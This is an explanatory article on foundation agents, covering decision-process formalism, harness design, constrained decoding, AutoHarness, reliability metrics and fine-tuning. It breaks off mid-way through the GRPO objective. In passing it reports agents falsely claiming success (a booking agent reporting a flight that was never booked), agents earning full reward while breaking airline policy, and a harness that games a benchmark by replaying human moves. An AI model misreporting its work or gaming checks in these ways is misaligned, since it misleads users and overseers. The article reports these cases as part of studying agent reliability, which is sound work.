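# Foundation agents: control, reproducibility and efficiency when pretrained models act step by step

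## How a pretrained model is turned into an agent

A foundation agent is a program that uses a large pretrained model to choose its actions in a task with many steps. The model is usually a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), but it can also be a vision-language model, which takes images as well. Given a goal, such as booking a flight or repairing software, the agent receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Companies and researchers run these agents on websites, in code repositories, in games and on robots.

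These agents fail in ways that a chatbot answering a single question does not. They attempt actions their environment does not allow, report success when they have not succeeded, and solve a task on one run but fail it on the next. Describing these failures precisely requires terms from the study of sequential decisions, which predates language models.

### The decision task

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, which the agent cannot see in full. The agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ. A transition function P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number rₜ to what the agent did. "Markov" means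 that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A single observation often leaves out something that matters, such as what the agent put in a drawer ten steps ago, so the agent chooses each action using its history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) and any rewards received so far. A policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each action after each history. The best policy has the highest expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. In many agent tasks, the only reward is a 1 for success at the end. If we ignore discounting, maximizing the expected return in these tasks means maximizing the chance of success. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

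Three test environments show what the symbols stand for. ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text game set in a simulated home. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, which *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses to illustrate the same formalism. In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline.

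| | Household game | Shopping site | Service desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Place and condition of every object | Condition of the site and the purchase | Company database and the conversation so far |
| Observation | Text about the present spot or the last command | Current page and the shopper's instruction | Tool results and customer messages |
| Action | "take knife 1 from countertop 2" | A search or a click | A database call or a message |
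| Transition | Rules of the game | The next page | Fixed program code for the database, a language model playing the customer |
| Reward | Success or failure | Share of the wanted features that the purchase has | 1 if the final database and the replies are right, else 0 |

### From predicting tokens to choosing actions

A language model by itself only assigns probabilities to tokens. The software around the model, called the harness, turns it into a policy. The harness writes a prompt that contains the task and the history so far. The model then generates tokens, and a parser searches them for an action. The environment executes that action and returns an observation, which the harness adds to the history before writing the next prompt.

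*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) includes a typical harness prompt for ALFWorld. The prompt describes the model's role as controlling a household robot and requires each reply to have one line beginning with "Thought:" and one beginning with "Action:". At every step, the harness appends the latest observation and a list of available actions to the conversation. It limits each episode to 25 steps.

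For a prompt x, the probability of an output y₁y₂…yₙ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on x and the tokens before it. The resulting policy gives each action the total probability of all outputs from which the parser extracts that action. A lenient parser may count "I'll open the fridge" and "open fridge 1" as the same action, while a strict one rejects the first. The remaining probability belongs to outputs that contain no usable action.

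An agent's policy therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the policy into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold, another word for the harness, and counts the tools as part of the environment. A new prompt or a stricter parser changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent always means testing the model and harness together.

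What counts as one action is partly a convention. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, treats everything the model outputs in one call as a single action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) separates plain text, which does not change the environment, from actions that query or change it. Plain text still affects later steps because it becomes part of the history. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses this by letting the model write "thoughts" between its commands, and most agents since have done something similar.

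### Three attempts to clean a knife

The ReAct experiments include three attempts by PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google language model, at one ALFWorld game. The agent starts in the middle of a kitchen, and its task is "put a clean knife in countertop". The attempts differ in the solved examples the harness placed in the prompt.

In the first attempt, the examples contained thoughts that break a task into parts. The model wrote a plan (find a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop) and a list of likely places. It visited six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop before it found knife 1 on countertop 2. It took the knife, walked to the sink and issued the command "clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1", which the game confirmed. Then it put the knife on countertop 1, completing the task in sixteen commands. It helped that the knife was in plain view, because the model had passed six closed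 cabinets and drawers without opening any of them.

The second prompt showed commands without thoughts. This time the model searched the countertops first and had the knife after three commands, far sooner than before. But it then tried to clean the knife at countertop 1 instead of at the sink, and the game replied "Nothing happens." This was an invalid action, meaning one that the environment cannot execute or does not permit in the current state. A person would walk to the sink and lose only one move. The model instead tried to pick up a second knife, then tried to pick up the first knife from where it had already taken it, then tried again to clean it at countertop 1, and it repeated this cycle until the record ends.

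This is partly because of the game's message. Shridhar and colleagues had already noticed that a failed action returns no useful information, so an agent that always picks its likeliest output tends to repeat the mistake. Their agent, BUTLER, searched for an alternative command after each failure. Yao and colleagues cite results in which BUTLER's best run solved 37% of games with this search and 22% without it. Newer agents have trouble with the same message. In a run printed in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent had to clean a cloth but picked up a hand towel. ALFWorld lets it hold only one object, so every later attempt to take something failed, with the same two-word message that the game gives for objects that can't be picked up.

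In the third attempt, the thoughts in the examples only restated the current subgoal. The model wrote "I need to find a clean knife", took the same knife from countertop 2, carried it to countertop 1 and put it down. The game accepted these commands, but the knife was still dirty and the task unsolved. The model then kept repeating that it needed to put the knife on the countertop, and kept trying to do so. Yao and colleagues suspect that the phrase "a clean knife" caused the error, since the model's text treats the knife as already washed from that point on.

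Agents in ALFWorld do not have to announce that they have finished. When a harness requires such an announcement, an error of this kind becomes a false report of success. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Only the database shows whether the flight was booked, so τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one instead of relying on the agent's report. *Reflexion* (2023) found milder cases in ALFWorld, where agents in failed runs commonly proceeded as if they held an object that they had never picked up.

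The attempts diverged at the first command, one going to the cabinets and the others to the countertops, because their prompts differed. Random sampling wasn't the cause, since the harness always took the model's most likely token. Many harnesses instead draw each token at random according to its probability. If the model gives "go to cabinet 1" a probability of 0.6 and "go to countertop 1" a probability of 0.4, two runs with an identical prompt will choose different first commands about half the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48), and every later step will then depend on a different history. Small numerical differences in the computation can make runs diverge even without random draws.

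### When the observation is an image

When an agent receives pictures, the formal task stays the same, but the observation and usually the set of actions change. ALFWorld allows a direct comparison because each text game has a matching version in a three-dimensional simulator, where the agent receives camera images and acts through small movements such as a step ahead or a turn to the left. For the simulator, BUTLER added a detector that turned each image into a sentence ("On table 1, you see a mug 1…") and a controller that turned each text command into movements.

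With text input, BUTLER solved 40% of tasks in rooms used in training and 35% in new rooms. With images, it solved 19% and 10%, respectively. When Shridhar and colleagues replaced the detector with the true list of objects and let the controller teleport the agent to its destination, success rose to 37% and 26%. Most of the drop from text to images therefore came from seeing and moving rather than from choosing what to do.

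A vision-language model needs no separate detector because it takes a screenshot and outputs an action directly, such as a click at certain coordinates. A click that misses the intended button is still a valid action, so the computer activates whatever is under the pointer. This kind of error is rare in text games. For agents in a web browser, Anthropic reports that using screenshots is slower than reading the page's underlying text but takes fewer tokens.

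### Controllability, reproducibility, efficiency

Controllability is how far an agent's actions stay within the format, rules and limits that its operators set. The cleaning command at the wrong countertop broke the game's rules and the game blocked it, but software does not block every violation. In τ-bench, the software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but nothing stops the agent from charging for the wrong number of bags, although the airline's written policy states the allowance. An agent can even earn the full reward while breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Counting invalid actions therefore gives only a lower bound on how often an agent steps outside its limits.

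Reproducibility can mean how consistently an agent behaves across repeated runs, or how closely a repeated study matches the original result. The first affects the second, because a study that runs a variable agent only once partly measures luck. Reproducible behaviour is not always good, since an agent can fail in the same way on every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore defines reliability more narrowly, as reproducible success across repeated executions of the same task.

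Efficiency is how much computation, money, time and training experience an agent needs to reach a given level of success. In one run in *R³L* (2026), an agent had to find a keychain and put it in a dresser. It searched the coffee table, side table, sofa, dresser and one armchair, then revisited the same places until it reached the limit of 25 steps. The keychain was on the other armchair. Every step added computation, because the agent called the model again with a longer history.

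### pass@k and pass^k

A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time or different ones on each attempt. Two measures help show this: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Developers of code-writing models adopted pass@k because tests can pick out a working program among many. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer gets only one attempt.

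If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k = pᵏ. For p = 0.7 and k = 5, pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998, while pass^5 is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The same agent looks nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on the measure. The high pass@5 is also useful only to a user who can tell which of the five attempts worked.

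Real tasks differ in difficulty, which can change these figures considerably. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and solves the other half with probability 0.4. Its average success rate is again 0.7, but its pass^5 is (1 + 0.4⁵)/2 ≈ 0.51, three times as high as before, and its pass@5 falls to about 0.96. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that whenever the chance of success varies with something the repeated attempts share, pass^k is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power k.

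In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, solved about 61% of tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on every one of eight attempts. If each task had had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have solved only about 2% (0.61⁸) all eight times. It was therefore reliable on a sizable share of the tasks and erratic on others, which the single-attempt figure does not show.

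With c successes in n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the simple formula for pass@k consistently understates it. By the same reasoning, the simple formula for pass^k overstates it. For example, seven successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 21/252 ≈ 0.08 for pass^5, while the simple formula gives 0.17. Many papers avoid the issue by reporting only pass@1, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that this figure too often comes from a single run.

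### Why pretrained models, and what to do about their faults

Before language models, the main way to obtain a policy was reinforcement learning from scratch, in which an agent with no prior knowledge tried actions and slowly learned to prefer those that earned rewards. Agents trained this way beat human players at board games and Atari video games, and robots learned to handle objects. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023) report in *Foundation Models for Decision Making* that learning one Atari game could take seven days of play on a graphics processor, and that what the agent had learned generally carried over poorly to new tasks. The agent also could not use the many articles and videos on the internet about how to play Atari games. Yang and colleagues argued that models pretrained on such material would already have that knowledge, solve tasks faster and generalize better.

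Results on ALFWorld had already given this hope some support. In the ReAct experiments, PaLM-540B reached 71% with two solved examples in its prompt, against 37% for BUTLER, which had trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. The comparison somewhat favors PaLM, since it leaves out the enormous cost of pretraining. Yao and colleagues also mention in a footnote that GPT-2, a far smaller language model, had done much better than BUTLER after fine-tuning on 3,553 training tasks. They set that result aside because the GPT-2 agent had trained on all task types together. The 71% was also the best result from six prompts, and the worst prompt, which differed only in its choice of examples, reached 48%.

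Prior knowledge let agents do a lot with little training, but they still had the faults seen in the three kitchen runs. Researchers have proposed three remedies. The first leaves the model as it is and improves the harness, so that software restricts the available actions, checks results and organizes further attempts. The second fine-tunes the model on interaction, so that it either imitates recorded good trajectories (supervised fine-tuning) or learns from the rewards its own actions earn (reinforcement learning fine-tuning). The third and most radical builds the agent mainly from interaction data and learned skills instead of adapting a model pretrained on text. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Position* and reserve the name "foundation agent" for the agents it would produce.

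## The case for controlling a fixed model with surrounding software

The argument for improving a model's harness instead of retraining the model starts with the drawbacks of retraining. In *AutoHarness*, a Google DeepMind paper, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning a flagship-size model is slow and expensive, and can make it worse at other things, such as following instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that most research groups could not afford to train a leading model, while a harness is cheap to change and quick to retest.

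The other half of the argument is that code can enforce a rule exactly. A model that has learned a rule follows it with some probability, whereas a line of code applies it every time. Chess shows the difference well. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's data science platform, held a tournament between language models. As SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, the models got no list of legal moves, and a model that tried an illegal move had three retries before it forfeited the game. On the first day, according to *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, only one match had more games ending in checkmate than in forfeits for illegal moves. Lou and colleagues attribute 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model, to illegal moves. A short program that knows the rules of chess could have caught every one of them. (The figure describes an older model. Google's Gemini 3 models play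 much better, as Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports.)

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows theoretically that a model capable of every step a harness requires can still be unable to represent the whole computation the harness builds from those steps. Training may therefore be unable to provide some benefits of a harness unless the model also gets bigger.

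### Schemas and token masks

The mildest form of control is to describe the allowed actions precisely. The harness gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, typed arguments and a description, and the model replies with a function call, usually in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such functions with a bare command line on programming tasks. The functions helped models weak at using the command line, while models good at it did well without them and cost less to run that way.

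Function calls also give the harness a convenient place to check the model's actions. Fan and colleagues' harness rejects any file path outside the project, blocks edits to files the model hasn't read, and classifies each action as allow, ask or deny. It returns errors to the model as observations, so a blocked action doesn't end the run.

A schema alone doesn't stop the model from misplacing a bracket or inventing a function. Constrained decoding makes these errors impossible. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. This adds little delay because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software converts the schema into a table of allowed tokens in advance and then just looks them up.

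Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under two conditions this cannot hurt. Let x be the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, and let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at step t of its answer. The masked probability of an allowed token is

P_C(sₜ | x, s₁…sₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | x, s₁…sₜ₋₁) / Zₜ.

Over all steps, the mask divides the probability of the full correct answer by Z₁Z₂…Z_T. No Zₜ is greater than 1, so this probability cannot fall, provided that the mask permits the correct answer and that the prompt and reasoning are the same with and without the mask. For example, if the correct answer had probability 0.6 and the model put 0.2 on format-breaking tokens at just one step, the mask raises the correct answer's probability to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

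Earlier studies found that forcing models to answer in JSON made them reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and traced most of that loss to differences in prompts and output formats. When they kept these the same, masking matched or beat free generation, with gains of up to 17.4%. But their tests used mathematics problems and letter puzzles, and agents break the first condition more easily.

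*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar requiring the model to name one of ten tools rules out the answer "no tool", so an agent with a legal question may call a weather service. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a related fault in a working product. When they required JSON output and offered tools at the same time, several open-weight models stopped calling tools. The mask that enforced the schema had blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, yet the output still conformed to the schema. They solved this by letting the model use its tools first and applying the schema only to the final response.

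Even a correct mask guarantees only the form of an action. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), two small models could choose only from functions that existed. Without reasoning first, the model with 1.5 billion parameters still chose the wrong function in 24.5% of cases, and the one with 7 billion in 9.5%.

### Checking an action against the situation

A fixed grammar doesn't capture whether an action is currently possible. The chess move "e2e4" is well formed in every position but legal in only some, so the harness needs code that checks the move against the board.

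The simplest harness rejects an illegal action and asks the model again. If the model gives legal actions a total probability q, and its tries are independent, the harness needs 1/q tries on average. A legal action a then has probability π(a)/q, so the legal actions keep their relative odds. With q = 0.9, all four of four tries would fail only once in 10,000 moves. The Kaggle rules allowed four tries, yet illegal moves still decided most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. Presumably a model that is wrong about the board position tends to repeat its mistake, so its tries are far from independent.

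Stricter harnesses leave the model less choice. In *Harness-R1* (2026), one model writes control code from records of failed runs. This code can block an action and prompt again, rewrite the action, or force a different one. A harness can also compute the legal actions and let the model choose only among them. *DemoEvolve* (2026) describes an even stricter program for the bluffing game Liar's Dice. It estimates the probability that the current bid is true and overrides a planned raise when challenging the bid has a clearly higher expected value.

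In the most extreme designs, code that the model wrote beforehand chooses the actions at run time. This can help when the model is too slow. In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play a real-time spaceship game. With an ordinary harness, the ship was often lost before the model's action arrived. Their harness lets the model write a controller that plays by itself until some event triggers another call to the model. After three losses, a controller took over and won 86 seconds into the session.

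### AutoHarness

Writing the checking code by hand for every new environment is a lot of work, so Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write it. They used 145 one- and two-player text games, including chess, Sudoku and blackjack, and removed the lists of available moves that some of the games print, so that the rules had to be learned from experience.

Each harness has two central functions. `propose_action` reads the board and returns a move, and `is_legal_action` reads the board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. Lou and colleagues describe three ways to use them. In an action filter, the code produces a set of legal moves and the model ranks them. In an action verifier, the model proposes a move and the code checks it. If the move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. In a code-only policy, `propose_action` chooses every move and the harness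 never calls the model. Most of the experiments use the verifier.

Gemini finds the code by a tree search in which each node is a version of the program and its children are attempts to improve it. Each version's score, which serves as the search heuristic, is the share of its moves that were legal. Always improving the highest-scoring version could trap the search in a bad approach, so Lou and colleagues use Thompson sampling. The algorithm uses each version's score to draw a random estimate of how promising it is, then works on the version with the highest estimate. It therefore works mostly on good versions but occasionally on weaker ones.

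To score a version, the system plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping when the code makes an illegal move or crashes. It sends at most five of the failures back to Gemini with their error messages. Gemini revises both functions if `is_legal_action` approved an illegal move, but only `propose_action` if `is_legal_action` correctly rejected the move. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out. In the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used for full matches, the search took 14.5 rounds on average, and chess took 64.

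In new runs with ten random seeds, the finished code produced only legal actions in all 145 games. The harness also improved play. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, Flash with the verifier earned an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone.

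The 100% figure did not fully hold in these matches. The verifier allowed some illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games, probably because the earlier runs tested moves proposed by the code itself, while in matches it had to check moves proposed by the model. The repair rules also respond only to illegal moves, so a verifier that wrongly forbids some legal moves, perhaps the best ones, could still get a perfect score.

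For the code-only policy, the heuristic also has to reward winning. It is 0 if the code makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's reward from 0 to 1. After up to 256 rounds of search per game, the resulting programs earned an average reward of 0.870 on the one-player games, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High, a late-2025 OpenAI model set to reason at length. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640.

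| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Legal moves, with verifier | Reward, Flash alone | Reward, with verifier | Reward, code only | Reward, GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen puzzle (sliding tiles) | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| Peg jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Bandit (options with unknown payoffs) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.398 | 0.208 | 0.459 | 1.000 |

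The code's win over GPT-5.2-High depends on peg jump, without which GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. The code did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. Still, it is remarkable that a small model could write programs that match a much stronger model. The Minesweeper program compares the numbers on neighboring squares to deduce which squares are safe, and guesses the least risky square when deduction fails. It assumes that the board has ten mines, so its risk estimates would be off on a board with a different number.

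### Bo An's proposal

AutoHarness learns its rules by trial and error, so they come with no proof of correctness. Bo An, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argued in 2026 for combining language models with older software that does offer such proofs. Early AI programs used logic to derive actions from explicit rules. They were reliable but brittle, and writing rules for every real situation proved too hard. Language models can handle almost any request but are less reliable. Their plans are partly random, errors build up over long tasks, and a plan that sounds sensible can break a constraint or rely on an ability the agent lacks. An concludes that the model should translate between ordinary language and a formal one, and leave the heavy computation to planners and solvers whose answers are provably correct. In An's view, making models ever larger is the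 wrong route to trustworthy agents.

For the knife task from ALFWorld, a programmer could use a planning language to define "clean" as an action with preconditions (the agent is at a sink and holds the object) and an effect (the object is clean). The language model would turn the request into a formal goal, a clean knife on the countertop. A planner would then search for a sequence of actions in which every precondition holds. It would never try to clean the knife at the countertop, which PaLM-540B did repeatedly.

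I find this convincing for the kitchen and less so for the world outside it.

 

An offers a research program without experiments, and its weak point is translating the user's request and surroundings into formal terms. A planner guarantees that a plan reaches the stated goal, but it can't guarantee that the goal is what the user meant or that the formal description matches the actual kitchen. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey otherwise enthusiastic about code, also notes that code can store or check information about physical surroundings and human intentions, but someone or something has to get that information right first.

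### Where exact rules run out

The most obvious objection is that a legal action need not be a good one. In the fifteen puzzle, the verifier raised the share of legal moves by twelve points, but the reward barely changed. Supporters can answer that an agent has to make legal moves before it can make good ones, and that code can also choose good moves, since the code-only policy did far better on the same puzzle. But a code-only policy works only where a program can calculate good moves. Lou and colleagues didn't try one in two-player games, where the program would have to reason about an opponent.

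AutoHarness also needed a separate harness for each game, even for different board sizes of the same game. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to build a library of reusable harnesses. Others have since made some progress. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a small model to adapt a general harness to each new task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) had models develop a single harness from a 49-line program for five kinds of work, including programming and customer service at a bank. On tasks held back from development, the harnesses that GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 developed raised their scores by about five points each, matching harnesses built by professional engineers. But the harness that the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for itself did worse than the original program.

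The hardest objection to answer is that many tasks have no rule that code can check. Lou and colleagues left out nine games, such as Mafia and Codenames, because their actions are free-form text or dialogue. Much of the work people want from agents is more like those games than like chess. In τ-bench, for instance, code could enforce the baggage allowance if someone wrote it in, but deciding whether a customer has really agreed to a return requires interpretation.

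*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models with five harnesses on a task of this kind, applying banking conduct rules, and used 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, and a harness that adds a reviewer did best. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 93.6% with the reviewer and 82.1% when it could reach the bank's policy only through search. The harness still matters a good deal here, but it no longer gives the exactness that made code attractive.

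### Automatic harness design since AutoHarness

Later in March 2026, *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) extended the search from legality checks to the whole harness. The system gives a coding agent the code, scores and complete run records of all earlier attempts and asks it for a better version. On a text classification task, the median candidate harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent had the complete records and 34.9% when it received only scores and summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the system found a harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4%, slightly more than the 74.7% of a strong hand-built one. However, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the evaluation.

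In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a corrected version of the benchmark, developing harnesses on some tasks and testing them on others. The average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after. They also compared harness search with making five attempts and letting the model pick the best without access to the tests. The five attempts raised success from 68.2% to 72.3%, while harness search lowered it to 67.4%.

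The results were different for games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played, with the same budget of actions. Wang and colleagues think this is because games leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback, which would also help explain why AutoHarness worked so well. But each of these harnesses fits only one game, and a high score on a known game can mean very little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) illustrates this with a harness, released for the purpose, that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

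Other groups have found gains that carry over to new tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts a change only after regression tests, and it improved results on held-out tasks for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reject any change that refers to a particular task. Their method raised GPT-5.4 from 54% to 66% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and the harness also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. Results still vary widely, however. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) let leading models build their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice. Scores across 27 runs ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and revision could make a good harness worse.

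The surrounding software, or harness, may matter less as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that an elaborate harness beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but by 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that models have absorbed much of what harnesses used to provide because developers now train them inside agent loops. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison in which the most capable model gained the most from a better harness on the harder tasks.

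*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* offers a sensible way to reconcile these results. Parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, while parts that manage long tasks or separate roles may not. Legality checks in games probably belong to the first kind, since GPT-5.2-High made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 one-player games without a harness. A permission check that keeps an agent out of other people's files is different because it is meant to block access even when the model attempts it.

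## The case for fine-tuning the model on its own actions

Permission checks can only block bad actions. Supporters of fine-tuning argue that better actions have to come from the model, and that pretraining alone doesn't provide them. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. Its predictions have no effect on anything, so it never learns the consequences of its own actions. PaLM-540B, for example, had presumably been trained on plenty of text about washing knives, yet it got stuck trying to clean one at a countertop. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) describe this as a mismatch between training, which optimizes tokens used for communication, and planning, which requires choosing between actions.

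Fine-tuning can make a very large difference in small models. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, on three sets of programming and command-line tasks. It averaged 2.7% before further training, 15.1% after imitating about 10,000 recorded trajectories, and 21.7% after reinforcement learning was then added.

### Imitating recorded trajectories

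Supervised fine-tuning needs a supply of good trajectories. Usually a stronger model, the teacher, attempts many tasks, and developers keep the attempts that succeeded. If the teacher took action a*ₜ after the history hₜ, training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(a*ₜ | hₜ).

The loss is zero if the student gives every recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. It excludes tokens that came from the environment, since the agent will never have to write them.

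Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories and raised its success on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, from 29.1% to 54.0%. They also found that the strongest agent is not necessarily the best teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of five candidate teachers on the benchmarks, but models trained on its trajectories averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for models trained on those of the weaker GLM-4.7. Discarding trajectories with fewer than five turns also improved results, even when the total amount of training text stayed the same.

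The student's training data contain only situations that a competent teacher reached, so they rarely include mistakes such as trying to clean a knife at a countertop. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that one error can lead a learner to observations unlike any in its demonstrations, where it is more likely to err again.

Suppose a student model errs on 1% of steps while it is in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first error. In a task of 50 steps, it will make about 11 mistakes on average, rather than the 0.5 that a 1% error rate suggests. In a task of 100 steps, it will make about 37. In this worst case, the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the task's length, until errors fill most of the task. Real agents sometimes recover, but *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents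 via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that drift does occur in practice. It represented the trajectories of software agents as numerical vectors and showed that students moved further from their teacher as a trajectory went on.

The 2010 paper proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The student acts, the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, and the student trains on those labels. The worst-case number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the task's length. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method by letting student and teacher take turns at random within a trajectory, with the teacher stepping in less often as training proceeds. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The best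 alternative, on-policy distillation, reached 26.2%. In that method, the student acts alone and the teacher scores what it wrote using token probabilities. DAgger also beat plain imitation and reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning run used only 293 tasks, while DAgger had 2,338 to draw on.

Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the student starts and the teacher takes over at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher took over, found it and fixed it. Training only on the teacher's turns improved results by 13% to 14% in relative terms over ordinary imitation. Training on the student's own attempts, even just the successful ones, could make the student considerably worse, because some successful attempts contained long loops of rereading the same files. An agent that learns from its own behaviour therefore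 needs a way to tell which behaviour was good.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Reinforcement learning gets that information from rewards. Most current methods for agents are based on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024. MS-GRPO, a multi-step version by Dilkes and colleagues, illustrates how it works.

The current model attempts the same task several times from the same starting state, with random sampling so that the attempts differ. The software adds up the rewards in each attempt and compares each total with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from above-average attempts more likely and tokens from below-average attempts less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

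The weights change in the direction that increases this objective:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σⱼ (1/|yⱼ|) Σₜ Σₖ min( w·Aⱼ, clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_up)·Aⱼ ) ] − β·D_KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and E for the average over tasks and sampled attempts.
- G is the number of attempts in the group, and j numbers them.
- |yⱼ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt j. The index t numbers the steps, and k the tokens within a step.
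- w is the probability of a token under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. It has its own value for every j, t and k.
- Aⱼ is the advantage of attempt j: its total reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
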